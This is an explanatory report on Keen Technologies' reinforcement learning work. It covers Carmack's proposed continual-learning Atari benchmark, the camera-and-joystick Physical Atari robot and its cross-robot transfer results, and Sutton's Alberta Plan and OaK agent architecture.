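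Carmack was more confident that the design of the network mattered more than the reinforcement learning algorithm. An agent tries only one action at a time, so the network has to estimate what the others would have been worth, a step that textbooks treat as a black box. He twice replaced his simple network with a large one designed to classify photographs, and both times the agent played worse. A network that processes patches of five by five pixels can compute everything that one with three-by-three patches can, yet it often learned less well.

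The team also looked for a better optimizer, the procedure that changes a network's weights. Most researchers use Adam, a refinement of SGD that adjusts each weight's step for the size of its recent gradients, so that weights with small gradients still move a useful distance. Nestler tried about a dozen newer optimizers on a set of games and found no clear advantage in any of them. Keen wrote in its slides that Adam is "still very hard to beat". Carmack gave no scores, so outsiders can't judge how close the other optimizers came. A year later, Javed and colleagues used a variant of Adam for most of the network in their Atari robot.

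Carmack also asked whether neural networks and backpropagation were the right foundation. Resetting parts of BBF's network during training makes it play much better, and he took this as a clear sign that something fundamental was wrong. He did not propose a replacement, and wrote that it was "scary to consider stepping away from standard practice".

### The proposed benchmark

Carmack proposed a new test for several of these problems at once. An agent would play about eight games in turn, repeating the set three times, with all 18 joystick actions available. The emulator would use sticky actions. Only scores from the last cycle would count, and there would be no separate test afterwards, so the agent would be scored while it was still learning. Carmack put question marks after several details, including the numbers of games and cycles, and whether to add a delay or run the games in real time.

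The slide gives the length as "400k frames per cycle", which probably means 400,000 frames for each game in each cycle. Eight games over three cycles would then total 9.6 million frames, or about 44 hours of play. This fits Carmack's description of the resources needed as close to those for Atari 100k, whose 26 games total 10.4 million frames. If the 400,000 frames covered all eight games, the total would be only 1.2 million.

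An ordinary Atari test starts with a fresh network for each game, so the agent has nothing to forget or carry over from earlier games. In Carmack's test, the agent would play a game for just under two hours, then spend 13 hours on the other seven before returning to it. A high score in the last cycle would require some combination of fast learning, good memory and useful transfer. The gap between visits is 700,000 actions at four frames each, which is shorter than the millions of learning steps Carmack had said he wanted agents to handle.

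He set BBF, learning each game from scratch, as the minimum to beat. Researchers would have to rerun it under the new rules, because its published results come from deterministic games. An agent could still beat BBF by learning faster, without remembering anything. Comparing the agent's scores in the first and last cycles would show whether earlier practice had helped. The test would also need a common scoring scale, since *Video Pinball* awards far more points than *Pong* and would dominate a simple total.

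Another problem is that if the game changes in the middle of play, the agent may treat the change as a death and attribute it to a mistake it never made. Carmack wanted either to signal interruptions separately or to switch only when a game ended.

The benchmark has no known public release. Javed and colleagues do not mention it in their 2026 paper, and in their main experiments the robot learned one game per run.

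### Other papers and code

Few other publications have a confirmed link to Keen. *Swift-Sarsa* (Javed and Sutton, July 2025) presents an algorithm that learns which of its inputs matter. Javed gave Keen as his affiliation, but according to a footnote he did the work at the University of Alberta, and Sutton listed only the university. The paper extends *SwiftTD* (Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton, 2024), in which none of the three listed a connection with Keen.

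*Swift-Sarsa* is relevant to one of Carmack's problems. He had observed that the right move in *Breakout* depends mostly on the dozen or so pixels that show the ball and paddle, out of many thousands. Javed and Sutton gave their agent up to 60,000 on-or-off inputs, only two of which were useful. When one of the two came on, the agent had to choose the matching action, and the reward arrived about five steps later. The other inputs turned on and off at random. Over 300,000 steps, the agent came close to the best possible average reward across a wide range of settings, though it did worse with 60,000 inputs than with 30,000. The task was much simpler than *Breakout*, where the ball moves, so no single pixel always shows it. Javed and Sutton thought the algorithm might rival neural networks on Atari with better-prepared inputs, but they had not tried it.

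Keen's main confirmed publication is the *Physical Atari* paper of June 2026, which came with the robot's code and building instructions. Five of the six researchers wrote it and thanked the sixth, Nestler, for his comments. Javed and colleagues were due to present it at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in mid-August, a month after Javed and Sutton announced they had left the company.

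## What did Keen's Atari-playing robot show?

Physical Atari is a robot and a small games machine that Keen built to study reinforcement learning outside simulation. Javed and colleagues report that a fairly ordinary learning algorithm can learn to play six Atari games within hours using a camera and a joystick. They also found that an agent trained on one robot plays worse on a second robot of the same design, and they take this as evidence that robots need to keep learning while in use.

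Carmack had shown an earlier version in May 2025. On Keen Technologies' slides he called it "kind of a stunt", but he valued the "contact with reality". That version used an Atari 2600+, a modern remake of the original console, and a gaming laptop. According to Keen Technologies' notes, several motors and joysticks failed, but the trickiest part was reading the score, which the agent needs for its reward. The team wrote several score readers and still worried that they would malfunction in front of the audience. The team dropped *Yar's Revenge*, which hides the score most of the time, and *Berzerk*, which moves it around the screen.

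### Real-time reinforcement learning

*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) defines real-time reinforcement learning as standard reinforcement learning, with the same rewards and goal, except that the world does not wait for the agent. The world moves forward one frame at fixed intervals. At each frame, it applies the action the agent has submitted by then. If there is none, it applies a default action, typically doing nothing.

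Travnik, Sutton and two colleagues had raised the issue in 2018. A year later, Ramstedt and Pal worked out a mathematical version in which the agent has exactly one time step to choose. If it picks an action after seeing frame 100, that action takes effect at frame 101, while the action chosen at frame 99 takes effect at frame 100. The agent therefore needs more information than the screen provides, so Ramstedt and Pal added the pending action to the description of the situation. With a longer delay, the agent has to keep track of more pending actions.

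A larger neural network may make better decisions, but it takes longer to make them. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Anokhin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) explain that if each layer takes time τ to compute, a network of N layers responds to an observation that is τ × N old.

A real-time agent can sometimes do better by taking longer to decide. Muppidi and colleagues built agents for simulated *Pac-Man*, *Tetris* and *Snake* that make quick moves while a slower search looks for a better one. A small extra network sets how many frames the search gets, and these agents did better than ones that always searched for the same length of time. Javed and colleagues mention varying the decision time as an option, but their robot decides at a fixed rate.

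### From the screen to the joystick

The game runs on what Keen calls the Atari Devbox, a Raspberry Pi 5 (a cheap single-board computer) with a five-inch screen and a 3D-printed case. It uses the same emulator as most Atari research and draws 60 frames a second. It also draws AprilTags, square black-and-white markers similar to QR codes, around the game. Four tags at the corners let the agent's computer find the game image and straighten it, even if the camera is at an angle.

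Two more tags beside the game show the reward, so the computer doesn't have to read the score. One shows whether the reward is 1, 0 or −1. The other changes whenever a new nonzero reward arrives, so the computer can tell two rewards in quick succession from a single one. The tags don't show the size of the reward, so in *Ms. Pac-Man* the agent gets 1 for eating a ghost or a dot, although a ghost earns far more points in the game.

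A webcam films the screen at 30 frames a second and sends uncompressed images, because compression would add delay. A desktop computer finds the tags, cuts out the game image, reads the reward and passes both to the agent, which picks one of the 18 joystick actions. The computer then sends commands to the Robotroller, a robot that holds an unmodified Atari joystick. One motor moves the stick up and down, another moves it left and right, and a third presses the fire button. The joystick's five wires run to the Devbox, which checks them just before it computes each new frame.

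The agent sends each action as soon as it has chosen it, then adjusts its weights before the next image arrives. Javed and colleagues take this ordering from the 2018 paper by Travnik and Sutton. If the agent learned before acting, every action would arrive later.

### A delay of 165 milliseconds

Keen's researchers measured the delay by starting a timer when the Devbox displayed a tag that stood for a particular action. The robot detected the tag through its camera and moved the joystick, and the timer stopped when the correct electrical signal arrived on the joystick's wires. They averaged 30 trials for each movement. Most movements took about 165 milliseconds, and a few took less than 130.

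In those 0.165 seconds, a game running at 60 frames a second shows about ten frames, and the camera, at 30 frames a second, takes about five. The agent chooses an action every two camera frames, or 15 times a second, so by the time an action reaches the game, the agent has usually chosen two more.

*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) divides such delays into the time taken to observe the world, compute a decision and carry it out, and notes that only the total matters to the agent. The 165 milliseconds cover the display, camera, basic image processing and motors, but not the time the neural network needs to choose an action, so the true delay in play is somewhat longer. Javed and colleagues call the figure comparable to human reaction times, but those include the time a person takes to decide.

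### Making the robot last

A learning robot may move its joystick hundreds of thousands of times, including many pointless movements early on. Keen wanted a machine that could do this for weeks without repairs. Much of the paper describes how the robot's parts failed and what the team did about it.

Most of the custom parts are 3D-printed plastic, which wears quickly when it rubs, so the designers put every moving part on ball bearings. This was awkward because two arms hold the same stick, and when one arm pushes it sideways, the other has to tilt with it. They solved this by making the arms' axes of rotation meet exactly at the point where the joystick pivots.

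In early tests some screws came loose, so the team glued them with threadlocker. Then the motors' plastic gears wore out, and the team switched to a more expensive model with metal gears. The plastic piece connecting the motor to its arm also broke on one robot, so they replaced that part with a metal one.

After these repairs, the joystick itself wore out, which the team traced to the way the motors moved. Each motor's controller sets how hard the motor pushes by adding three terms. The proportional term depends on how far the motor still has to go, the integral term on how much error has built up over time, and the derivative term, which damps the movement, on how fast the error is changing. The factory settings used only a large proportional term, which made the motors jerk. Keen's researchers made the movements smoother by using small proportional and derivative terms and a large integral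 term.

The new settings caused a different problem. If something blocked a motor, the integral term kept growing, the current shot up, and someone had to restart the motor by hand. The team added what it called a reflex, a short piece of code that constantly checks the current. If it exceeds 1,200 milliamps, the code commands the motor to stay where it is and cuts its torque for one millisecond. Javed and colleagues compare this to the human reflex that protects muscles and tendons from too much tension. They suggest adding reflexes to other robots so that a learning agent can try things without breaking the machine.

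They write that, with these changes, they used the same joystick continuously for weeks without significant wear, but they give no log of those weeks. In the published version, they thank two people for finding a weak spot in a part that "repeatedly broke", but don't say which part it was or when it broke.

Javed and colleagues say Physical Atari costs under $1,000. The Robotroller's bought parts cost about $400, and a consumer 3D printer can make the rest in around 12 hours. They don't give a full breakdown, so it is unclear whether the total includes the desktop computer, which the paper counts as part of the system.

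### The learning algorithm

The agent's neural network takes in a color image of 128 by 128 pixels. The agent makes this image by keeping a running average of recent camera frames and rescaling it to a standard brightness and contrast. A moving ball leaves a faint trail in the average, so the network gets some information about motion without taking several separate frames as input.

The image passes through convolutional layers with three-by-three-pixel pattern detectors. The first layer has 24 detectors, and the number doubles with each layer after that. Between layers, the network halves the width and height by keeping only the largest value in each small neighborhood, and it sets negative values to zero. When the image has shrunk to two by two, a final linear layer turns it into a single number, the estimated value.

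The network also receives a running average of the agent's recent actions, which enters just before the second convolutional layer. Eight numbers describe each action: three for up, neutral or down, three for left, neutral or right, and two for whether the fire button is pressed. Most Atari networks take only the screen as input and output a separate value for each possible action. This network outputs one value for a combination of screen and actions, so the agent presumably has to evaluate each of the 18 actions separately to compare them.

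The action history is useful because of the delay. When the agent chooses an action, about two of its earlier choices are still on their way to the joystick and do not yet show on the screen. In 2025, Carmack had found another reason for it, which is that a physical joystick has to pass through other positions to reach a new one, so the game may register an action the agent never chose. This caused trouble in *Atlantis*, where the joystick's direction decides which gun fires.

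The network learns from 12-step returns. The rule for the drive home looked only one step ahead. The robot instead adds up the rewards from 12 camera frames before it falls back on an estimate:

target = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ¹¹R₁₂ + γ¹² × V(S₁₂)

Here R₁ to R₁₂ are the rewards in those frames, V(S₁₂) is the value estimate at the end of them, and γ is 0.99. Twelve frames last 0.4 seconds. An action takes about five frames to reach the game, so a one-step target would contain no reward caused by the action, while a 12-step target can contain about seven frames of its consequences. With γ at 0.99 per frame, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 5% of an immediate one. This discount suits games that give points every few seconds better than games with rare rewards.

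The estimate V(S₁₂) comes from a target network, a copy of the network that stays fixed for 32 frames and is then updated to the current weights. Without this copy, every adjustment to the network would immediately change the targets it was learning from. The agent also uses the target network to choose its actions, except for one in 64, which it chooses at random. At 15 choices a second, that is roughly one random action every four seconds.

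Every four frames, the agent adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the targets. Each adjustment uses a batch of 16 examples from the replay buffer, the four newest and 12 chosen at random. Since four new examples arrive between adjustments, the agent learns from each one immediately, and then about three more times on average from memory. The convolutional layers use AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and their step size is 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006. The last layer uses SGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous change, and its step size is one-eighth as large.

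Nearly all of this was standard by 2026. The experiment's stated aim was to test whether existing algorithms could learn on the robot, so using familiar methods made sense. However, the experiment does not show that an agent can do without a replay buffer, which Sutton hoped was possible.

### Learning six games

The agent learned *Pong*, *Seaquest*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Assault*, *Asterix* and *Kangaroo*, always with the same settings. Of these, only *Ms. Pac-Man* had been among the eight games in Carmack's 2025 demonstration. Each run started with an untrained network and lasted five and a half hours. The researchers repeated each game four or five times, for a total of about 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. The agent improved on all six games, and the runs of each game gave similar results.

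The robot learned quickly compared with agents trained on the usual 200 million frames. The Devbox draws about 1.2 million frames in five and a half hours, which is still three times as many as an agent gets for one game in Atari 100k. Unlike agents in that test, the robot also had to deal with a delay and a camera image.

The paper is less informative about how well the robot plays. Its main measure is the average reward per camera frame since the start of the run, which includes the clumsy early play. In *Pong*, this average stayed below zero, so the agent lost more points than it won over a whole run. It probably played better by the end. In a later 12-hour experiment, the researchers plotted the average over one hour at a time, and the scale for *Pong* goes up to 0.0037 per frame, which would mean outscoring the opponent by almost seven points a minute.

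Because the tags reduce every reward to 1, 0 or −1, most of these results can't be converted into ordinary game scores. Javed and colleagues also didn't have a person play on the same setup. Carmack said in 2025 that human-level play "looks feasible", but the paper doesn't show whether he was right.

The 145 hours are good evidence that the machine is reliable, though they amount to six days, not the "weeks" in the section's heading. Javed and colleagues include a photograph of three complete setups, so they may have divided the hours among several robots.

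### A second robot

In the second experiment, the agent trained on each of the six games for six hours, and the researchers saved its network. They then tested it twice without further learning, once on the robot and joystick it had trained with and once on another pair built in the same way. It did worse on the other pair in all six games, especially those that need precise timing. In *Pong*, the agent moved the paddle toward the ball but kept narrowly missing it.

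If the robot made no difference and each game were a coin toss, the original robot would win all six only once in 64 times, so this is probably not luck. But the paper describes only one other robot, which may have been a worse machine, with a looser joystick or a slower motor, on which any agent would score lower. The other explanation is that each agent had adapted to its own robot. Only the reverse test, in which agents train on the second robot and move to the first, could distinguish the two, and the paper does not report one.

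Even "identically built" hardware can differ. Keen's researchers set the motor positions for each action by hand, and a slightly wrong setting could make the stick respond a moment late. In that case, someone with a screwdriver and the calibration tool might fix the problem faster than a learning algorithm could.

Finally, the researchers let the agent keep learning on the second robot in *Pong* and *Kangaroo*, and its play improved. They did three runs of one game and two of the other, and compared these with runs in which the agent stayed on its first robot for the whole 12 hours. This comparison is useful because an agent may improve with practice even if nothing has changed. They do not quantify how much of the loss the agent recovered. They also did not train a new agent from scratch on the second robot, which would have shown how much the earlier training helped there.

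### Do robots have to learn on the job?

Javed and colleagues write in their abstract that the results "underscore the importance of on-device adaptation". They say only that learning on the individual robot "can be advantageous" next to the chart of the two robots. The experiments better support the second statement, because the researchers tried no other remedy.

Other laboratories have since confirmed that small physical differences can greatly reduce a robot's performance. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, trained a robot arm to lift a box onto a desk by imitating 50 human demonstrations. When they moved the trained network to a second arm, the success rate fell from 98% to 18%. The two arms were the same model, made two years apart, and used the same control software. When the researchers replayed a single recorded movement 50 times, the first arm missed its intended path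 by 6 millimeters on average and the second by 33.

The researchers' remedy took much less work than retraining. They taught the network to predict how the robot's hand should move, then used a simple linear formula to calculate which command would produce that movement on a particular arm. Fitting the formula took about a minute of random movements, and success on the second arm rose to 84%. The formula also keeps adjusting during use, by the 1960 rule that Sutton started from. When the researchers increased the weight of the box from 90 to 530 grams, the adjusting robot still succeeded 92% of the time, while the ordinary one never did.

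This is on-device adaptation, so it partly supports Javed and colleagues. But only a few dozen numbers have to change, and the large network can stay as it is. The robot also doesn't need a reward to learn, because it can compare the commanded movement with the actual one.

*Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that adapts without changing any weights once it is in use. When the researchers shifted the joints of robot arms by small, constant amounts, the success rate on four delicate tasks, such as putting a cap on a marker, fell from 89% to between 5% and 8%. After each attempt, an extra network condenses a recording of it into a short code that corrects the next attempt. With up to six attempts, the robot regained 80% to 84% of the lost performance. The extra network had learned beforehand from recordings of robots with deliberately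 shifted joints, so it may not help with kinds of faults missing from those recordings.

Another possibility is to train on several robots from the start. *USER* (2026) describes a system that trained four robot arms at two sites simultaneously, and a single network that learned to control two different kinds of arm. An agent trained on many robots might depend less on the quirks of any one, though the paper reports no test of the network on an unfamiliar arm.

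None of these arms had to hit a moving ball, and in two of the three projects the robots imitated people instead of learning from reward, so their methods might work less well in *Pong*. But they are the obvious alternatives to Keen's approach, and someone could test at least the first method on Physical Atari by recalibrating the second robot before the agent plays.

### Simulation against the physical game

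Javed and colleagues list three ways to teach a robot: in simulation, from recordings of human operators, or directly on the machine. They suggest using Physical Atari to compare the three, but they tried only teaching directly on the machine. They expect a simulation to differ from a real robot even more than two real robots differ from each other.

In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) made part of this comparison on their own platform, which they had finished before Keen's became available. One computer plays *Breakout* on another. It receives the screen image through a camera and the reward by cable. It presses keys through a small circuit board that imitates a keyboard, so the system has no moving parts to wear out. The equipment costs less than $400, not counting the computers.

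The researchers trained three agents for 10 million steps each with DQN, DeepMind's standard Atari algorithm. The first learned in ordinary simulation, which took about 7 hours. The second saw the game through the camera, but the game still waited for its decisions, and training took about 8 days. The third played the full physical version, in which the game did not wait, and training took about 19 days. They then scored the agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player.

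| Where the agent trained | Where it played | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulation | 11.6 |
| Simulation | Camera image, game waits | 0.01 |
| Simulation | Full physical version | 0.02 |
| Camera image, game waits | Same | 0.65 |
| Full physical version | Same | 0.49 |

The agent from the simulation fell from far above human level to almost random play, and the camera image alone was enough to cause the drop. To a person, the image looks only slightly blurred, dim and distorted. The agent trained on the physical version did much better on that version, as Javed and colleagues would expect, but it reached only half the human level after 19 days.

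This was a hard test for simulation. Zhou and colleagues trained one agent per condition on one game, in a standard simulator with perfect images and no delay. Engineers who plan to move an agent to a real robot often vary the images and delays in simulation so that the agent learns to tolerate them. The experiment therefore measures the gap for an agent without that preparation.

When Zhou and colleagues also shifted the camera image by five pixels, the scores of both agents trained with the camera fell to 0.02. Training in the physical world had fitted them to one exact arrangement of the equipment without making them more adaptable. Keen's corner tags should prevent this failure, since the computer uses them to find the game image again after the camera moves, but the agent did not have to learn that correction because Keen engineered it into the system.

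A personal project suggests what better preparation could achieve. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot* describes how a developer taught a Stretch 3, a commercial household robot, to play *Pong* with an arcade joystick after training only in simulation. The robot took about 300 milliseconds to move the stick, almost twice the Robotroller's total delay. The developer measured about 1,100 of these movements and built their varying delays into the simulated game. Training then took around 500 million steps, compared with 3 million for a game without delay. The physical robot won by finding a position from which it hardly had to move, a trick that may not work outside *Pong*. The page gives no score for the real games.

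## What design for an intelligent agent was Sutton developing in the same years?

While at Keen, Sutton was developing a design called OaK, short for "Options and Knowledge". An OaK agent would start knowing nothing about its world. While in use, it would set itself small problems, learn to solve them, learn what each solution leads to, and plan with that knowledge. The design grew out of the Alberta Plan, which Sutton published about a year before he joined Keen. In May 2026 he still had no large-scale example of it to show.

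### The Alberta Plan

In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) planned five to ten years of basic research. They described the problem of AI as maximizing reward through continual sensing and acting, with limited computing power and possibly among other agents.

Their basic agent has four parts. Perception condenses the agent's past experience into a summary of its present situation, called the state. Policies choose actions, and value functions estimate the reward to come. A transition model, or world model, predicts the state and reward that will follow an action. The first three parts have to work at every moment. Planning with the model is slower and runs in the background, so the agent may make a safe, noncommittal move while it thinks, as a chess player might.

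The plan also has a rule, called temporal uniformity, that the agent's algorithms treat every moment alike. There is no training period, and an agent that learns or plans does so at every step. Sutton and his co-authors admit that they adopted the rule partly to limit the number of designs they have to consider, and that some situations may call for an exception.

The twelve steps build up to a complete agent:

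| Steps | Aim |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Learn continually from examples, first with fixed inputs, then with features that the learner builds itself |
| 3–6 | Do the same for predictions over time, then for choosing actions |
| 7–9 | Plan with a learned model, including a first full prototype that looks only one action ahead |
| 10–11 | Add options, then a process for replacing the useless ones (the Oak architecture) |
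| 12 | Use such an agent to increase the abilities of a person or another agent |

The steps are ordered to bring out the hard problems early, in the simplest setting where they occur. In step one the learner doesn't act. It predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, while the correct weights slowly drift. It can't change which inputs it gets, but it can learn which of them matter.

In step two it can also build new features out of old ones. The commuting agent might combine "rain" and "Friday" into "rainy Friday", which could predict traffic jams better than the two separately. But the agent has room for only so many features, so to try a new one it has to decide which old one to discard, and when.

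The 2022 document calls this step "Supervised feature finding", but Sutton now calls it continual deep learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode about Oak Lab, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he described it as "almost the most important" step because "it unlocks everything else". The later steps all need networks that keep learning while in use. A world model, for example, helps little with planning if learning something new damages what it learned before.

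Javed said on the podcast that this happens when developers update a whole network from one example. Companies that keep updating a product can avoid it by pooling data from many users into a large batch, but an agent with a single stream of experience can't. Sutton and Javed propose to fix it by combining a separate step size for each weight with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

### The big world hypothesis

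Sutton's main reason for wanting agents to learn all the time is the big world hypothesis, the claim that the world is far more complex than any agent. He said the idea had been around in Alberta for five or ten years before Javed wrote it up. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The world contains other agents with minds as complex as one's own, so no agent can model the world completely.
2. An agent's knowledge must therefore be approximate, and often badly so.
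3. A rough approximation can't fit every part of the world well, but it can fit the part where the agent is now.
4. The agent will go on to meet other parts, so it has to keep adjusting its approximation.

The first step is convincing if "model" means a complete copy. Javed pointed out that if the two largest systems in the world were equally complex, neither could model the other. But an agent rarely needs a complete copy of anything. A thermostat works for decades in a very big world because almost nothing it ignores affects its job. So the argument also needs the premise that what the agent leaves out matters for its reward.

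The step from approximate knowledge to continual learning also needs more support. Suppose the commuting agent can store only one number for the length of its trip, which alternates between 30 minutes for a hundred days and 40 minutes for the next hundred. The best fixed estimate, 35 minutes, is wrong by five minutes every day. If the agent instead keeps updating its estimate with a step size of 0.1, the error is ten minutes just after a change, nine the next day, and about one minute on average over the hundred days.

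If the trip instead switches between 30 and 40 minutes at random each morning, the average error is five minutes whether or not the agent keeps learning. If the slow days are the snowy ones, an agent with a snow sensor and room for two numbers can learn both times and then stop learning. So continual learning helps only if conditions last long enough to learn from and the agent can't store an answer for each of them in advance. The size of the world makes the second condition plausible but is irrelevant to the first. The benefit must also outweigh the damage from forgetting.

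Javed accepted that some of the adjustment could happen in an agent's temporary state, as when a chatbot uses what a person has just told it, but he thought the weights had to change too. His example was people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching their feet. The example shows how something can stop being true after decades, though an agent would need to adapt to such a change even if its world were small.

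In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize part of the argument mathematically. They treat the agent as part of its environment. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbors. With the right starting pattern, the grid can run any computer program, including an agent. However large that agent is, it takes up only a finite part of the grid.

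They prove that such an agent is always limited by its capacity, and they show that it falls short of its best if it ever stops learning. The second result depends on the goal they give the agent, "interactivity", which favors behavior that grows more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past. In practice, they measure interactivity by how much lower the agent's prediction errors are when it keeps learning than when it stops. An agent with that goal needs to keep learning almost by definition, but one with a simpler goal, such as getting home quickly, might not.

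The experiments are more directly useful to Sutton. Ordinary deep networks had difficulty sustaining their interactivity, while deep linear networks, which are mathematically much simpler, sustained more of it as they grew. This fits his view that continual deep learning is still an unsolved problem.

Researchers can't easily study in the laboratory how often real environments change at a pace that suits learning. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that the artificial worlds researchers use change in unnatural ways and poorly represent a small agent in a much bigger world.

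### Design time and run time

Oak was step eleven of the Alberta Plan. In August 2025 Sutton devoted a talk to it at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Edmonton. The abstract, in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), lists three special features: every part learns continually, every weight has its own step size, and the agent continually creates new abstractions in five steps.

Sutton distinguishes between design time, when engineers build an agent, and run time, when the agent is in use. A language model gets nearly all its knowledge at design time. Sutton wants the design to contain nothing specific to any world, so that the agent learns everything about its world from experience at run time. Only computing power would limit how sophisticated the agent could become.

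He repeated the case in a lecture at MIT in May 2026. According to *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, he said that learning at run time isn't enough: "You have to be able to get more complex". He imagined that the core of such an agent might take "something like five pages of code".

Each of the "options" in the name consists of a policy, which chooses the actions, and a rule for when to stop. Sutton introduced the idea with Doina Precup and Satinder Singh in 1999. Driving to the airport is an option, and so is opening a door. A single action counts as an option that stops after one step. Options matter for planning because they can last much longer than single actions. Without them, an agent that makes 15 decisions a second, like Keen's robot, would have to think through 900 actions to plan one minute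 ahead.

The "knowledge" is the transition model, which predicts the likely result of carrying out an option. Javed told Sequoia Capital that agents should learn from "simulators they make themselves", because an agent can correct its own model when the model turns out to be wrong. If engineers built the simulator, the agent has to wait for them to notice the error.

### Opening a door in five steps

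In *The Era of Experience*, notes on one of Sutton's talks, Gu (2025) illustrates the five steps with a door. The agent could be an office robot that earns reward for delivering mail and loses it for bumping into things.

The robot first constructs a feature, a number it computes from what it senses. This feature is 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed. Nobody gives the robot this feature or tells it what a door is, so it has to build the feature from simpler ones, such as edges and patches of light.

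The robot then sets itself the subtask of getting the door open. It sets subtasks only for the features it ranks as most useful. At MIT, Sutton showed a video of a baby going from toy to toy, apparently trying to make each one do something again, and said, "We have to create our own sub-problems."

In Gu's version the robot simply asks how to make the door open. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it should also keep counting its ordinary reward, since it might otherwise learn to ram the door. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the robot tries to maximize:

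reward on the way + estimated value of the final situation + (w̄ − w) × x

Here x is the feature, and w is its weight in the robot's value estimate, which is how much an open door is currently worth. The bonus weight w̄ is one of the highest values w has had. If there is no mail behind the door today, w might be 0, but last week there was mail and w was 5, so stopping with the door open earns a bonus of 5. If ramming the door carries a penalty of 8 and turning the handle a penalty of 1, ramming totals −3 and turning the handle +4, other things being equal. The robot therefore learns to turn the handle even when it doesn't need the door open, and can use the skill when there is mail again.

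Solving the subtask produces an option. Its policy is to approach the door, turn the handle and pull, and its stopping rule is to end the option as soon as stopping is worth at least as much as continuing. The robot can learn some of this while doing other things, such as when it happens to lean on the handle. Reinforcement learning researchers call this off-policy learning because the agent learns about one way of behaving while following another.

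Next the robot learns a model of the option, which predicts the total reward along the way and the features of the situation at the end. Here it might predict a reward of -1, an open door and a view of the hallway. If someone locks the door one day in four, the model will learn to predict 0.75 for "door open", an average that matches no actual state of the door. The average is harmless if the value estimate is a weighted sum of features, because the value of the average features then equals the average of the values. With a more complicated value function, the average could mislead the robot.

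Finally, the robot plans. It updates the value of a situation S by comparing its options:

new V(S) = the highest total, over all options, of predicted reward + V(predicted situation at the end)

Suppose the robot learns that mail has arrived in the hallway, so that standing at the open door is now worth 10. From across the room, it can calculate that opening the door is worth −1 + 10 = 9, without moving or planning how to grip the handle. If no other option is worth more, it sets off for the door.

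The robot can then use its features to build further ones. "Door open" might become part of "in the mail room", which would lead to another subtask, option and part of the model. Under the 2022 plan, if the model of an option never proves useful in planning, the agent deletes it along with the option and the subtask, and tries a new feature. Sutton and his co-authors suggested that an agent could also combine options, as a pianist combines notes in a chord.

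### What works and what is missing

The subtask paper tested the later steps in small grid worlds. The simplest has two rooms joined by a hallway, with 72 cells the agent can occupy. Reaching the goal in the second room gives a reward of 1, but the direct route to the hallway crosses an area where every step gives a reward of -1. An option that took reward into account went around this area to reach the hallway, and an agent that planned with it found a good route much faster than one that planned with single actions. An option that took the shortest path to the hallway made planning slower than having no option.

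When the bonus weight was 100 instead of 1, the reward-respecting option also went straight through the penalized area. In a larger four-room world with some randomness, Sutton and colleagues found their options more useful for planning than those from three other methods.

However, the researchers gave the agent its features, one for each cell, and chose the hallway as the subtask in the two-room world. They also ran the steps one after another, while an OaK agent would run them all at once. The experiments therefore support the last four steps on a small scale but don't test the first, in which an agent has to discover for itself that the hallway is worth noticing.

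In the 2025 talk, Sutton listed eight jobs that an OaK agent would do in parallel, including ranking its features and keeping track of how useful everything is, and he was open about which were unfinished. He thought some were already done and others would be done once researchers had reliable continual deep learning. For some of the others, he thought there were plenty of ideas but no specific proposal, and some looked easy but had to wait for the rest.

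The missing proposal was almost certainly for building new features. At MIT nine months later, Sutton named that and continual learning as the two unsolved problems. He said researchers had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years, and that he had no large-scale examples to show mainly because "we don't have it yet". Of the jobs, posing subtasks is the most likely to count as done, since the 2022 paper gives an exact formula for it.

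On the podcast, Sutton went further and said that no one in the field had learned a model and then planned with it, though he suspected there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is a well-known one. It learned its own model of Atari games, chess and Go and used it to plan, and Javed and colleagues cite it in *Physical Atari*. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to models with "self-discovered abstractions", which is easier to defend because MuZero plans one move at a time.

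Others are working on parts of the same problem. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) presents an algorithm called AgentOWL. If none of the options AgentOWL has practiced for reaching a goal is good enough, it creates a new sub-goal and adds an option for it, with a provisional model of what that option would do. This resembles the middle of Sutton's cycle, but AgentOWL works backward from a target goal, while an OaK agent would create subtasks from its own features and might not need them until much later.

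*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that having options doesn't show that an agent can organize them into plans at several levels, or interrupt one plan and resume it later. If the mail robot has to ring for someone to unlock the door, it should sort letters while it waits, but OaK's five steps don't explain how to coordinate the two plans.

### Does OaK ignore the bitter lesson?

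Several researchers discussed the 2025 talk outside the lecture hall for TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast. Jake Beck found it odd that Sutton warned against building in structure and then described an agent with a lot of it, including options, subtasks and a planner. He thought a system with memory and enough varied tasks could learn to plan by itself. Alex Goldie agreed that an intelligent agent might well need these abilities, but thought designers should make sure they can emerge instead of building them in.

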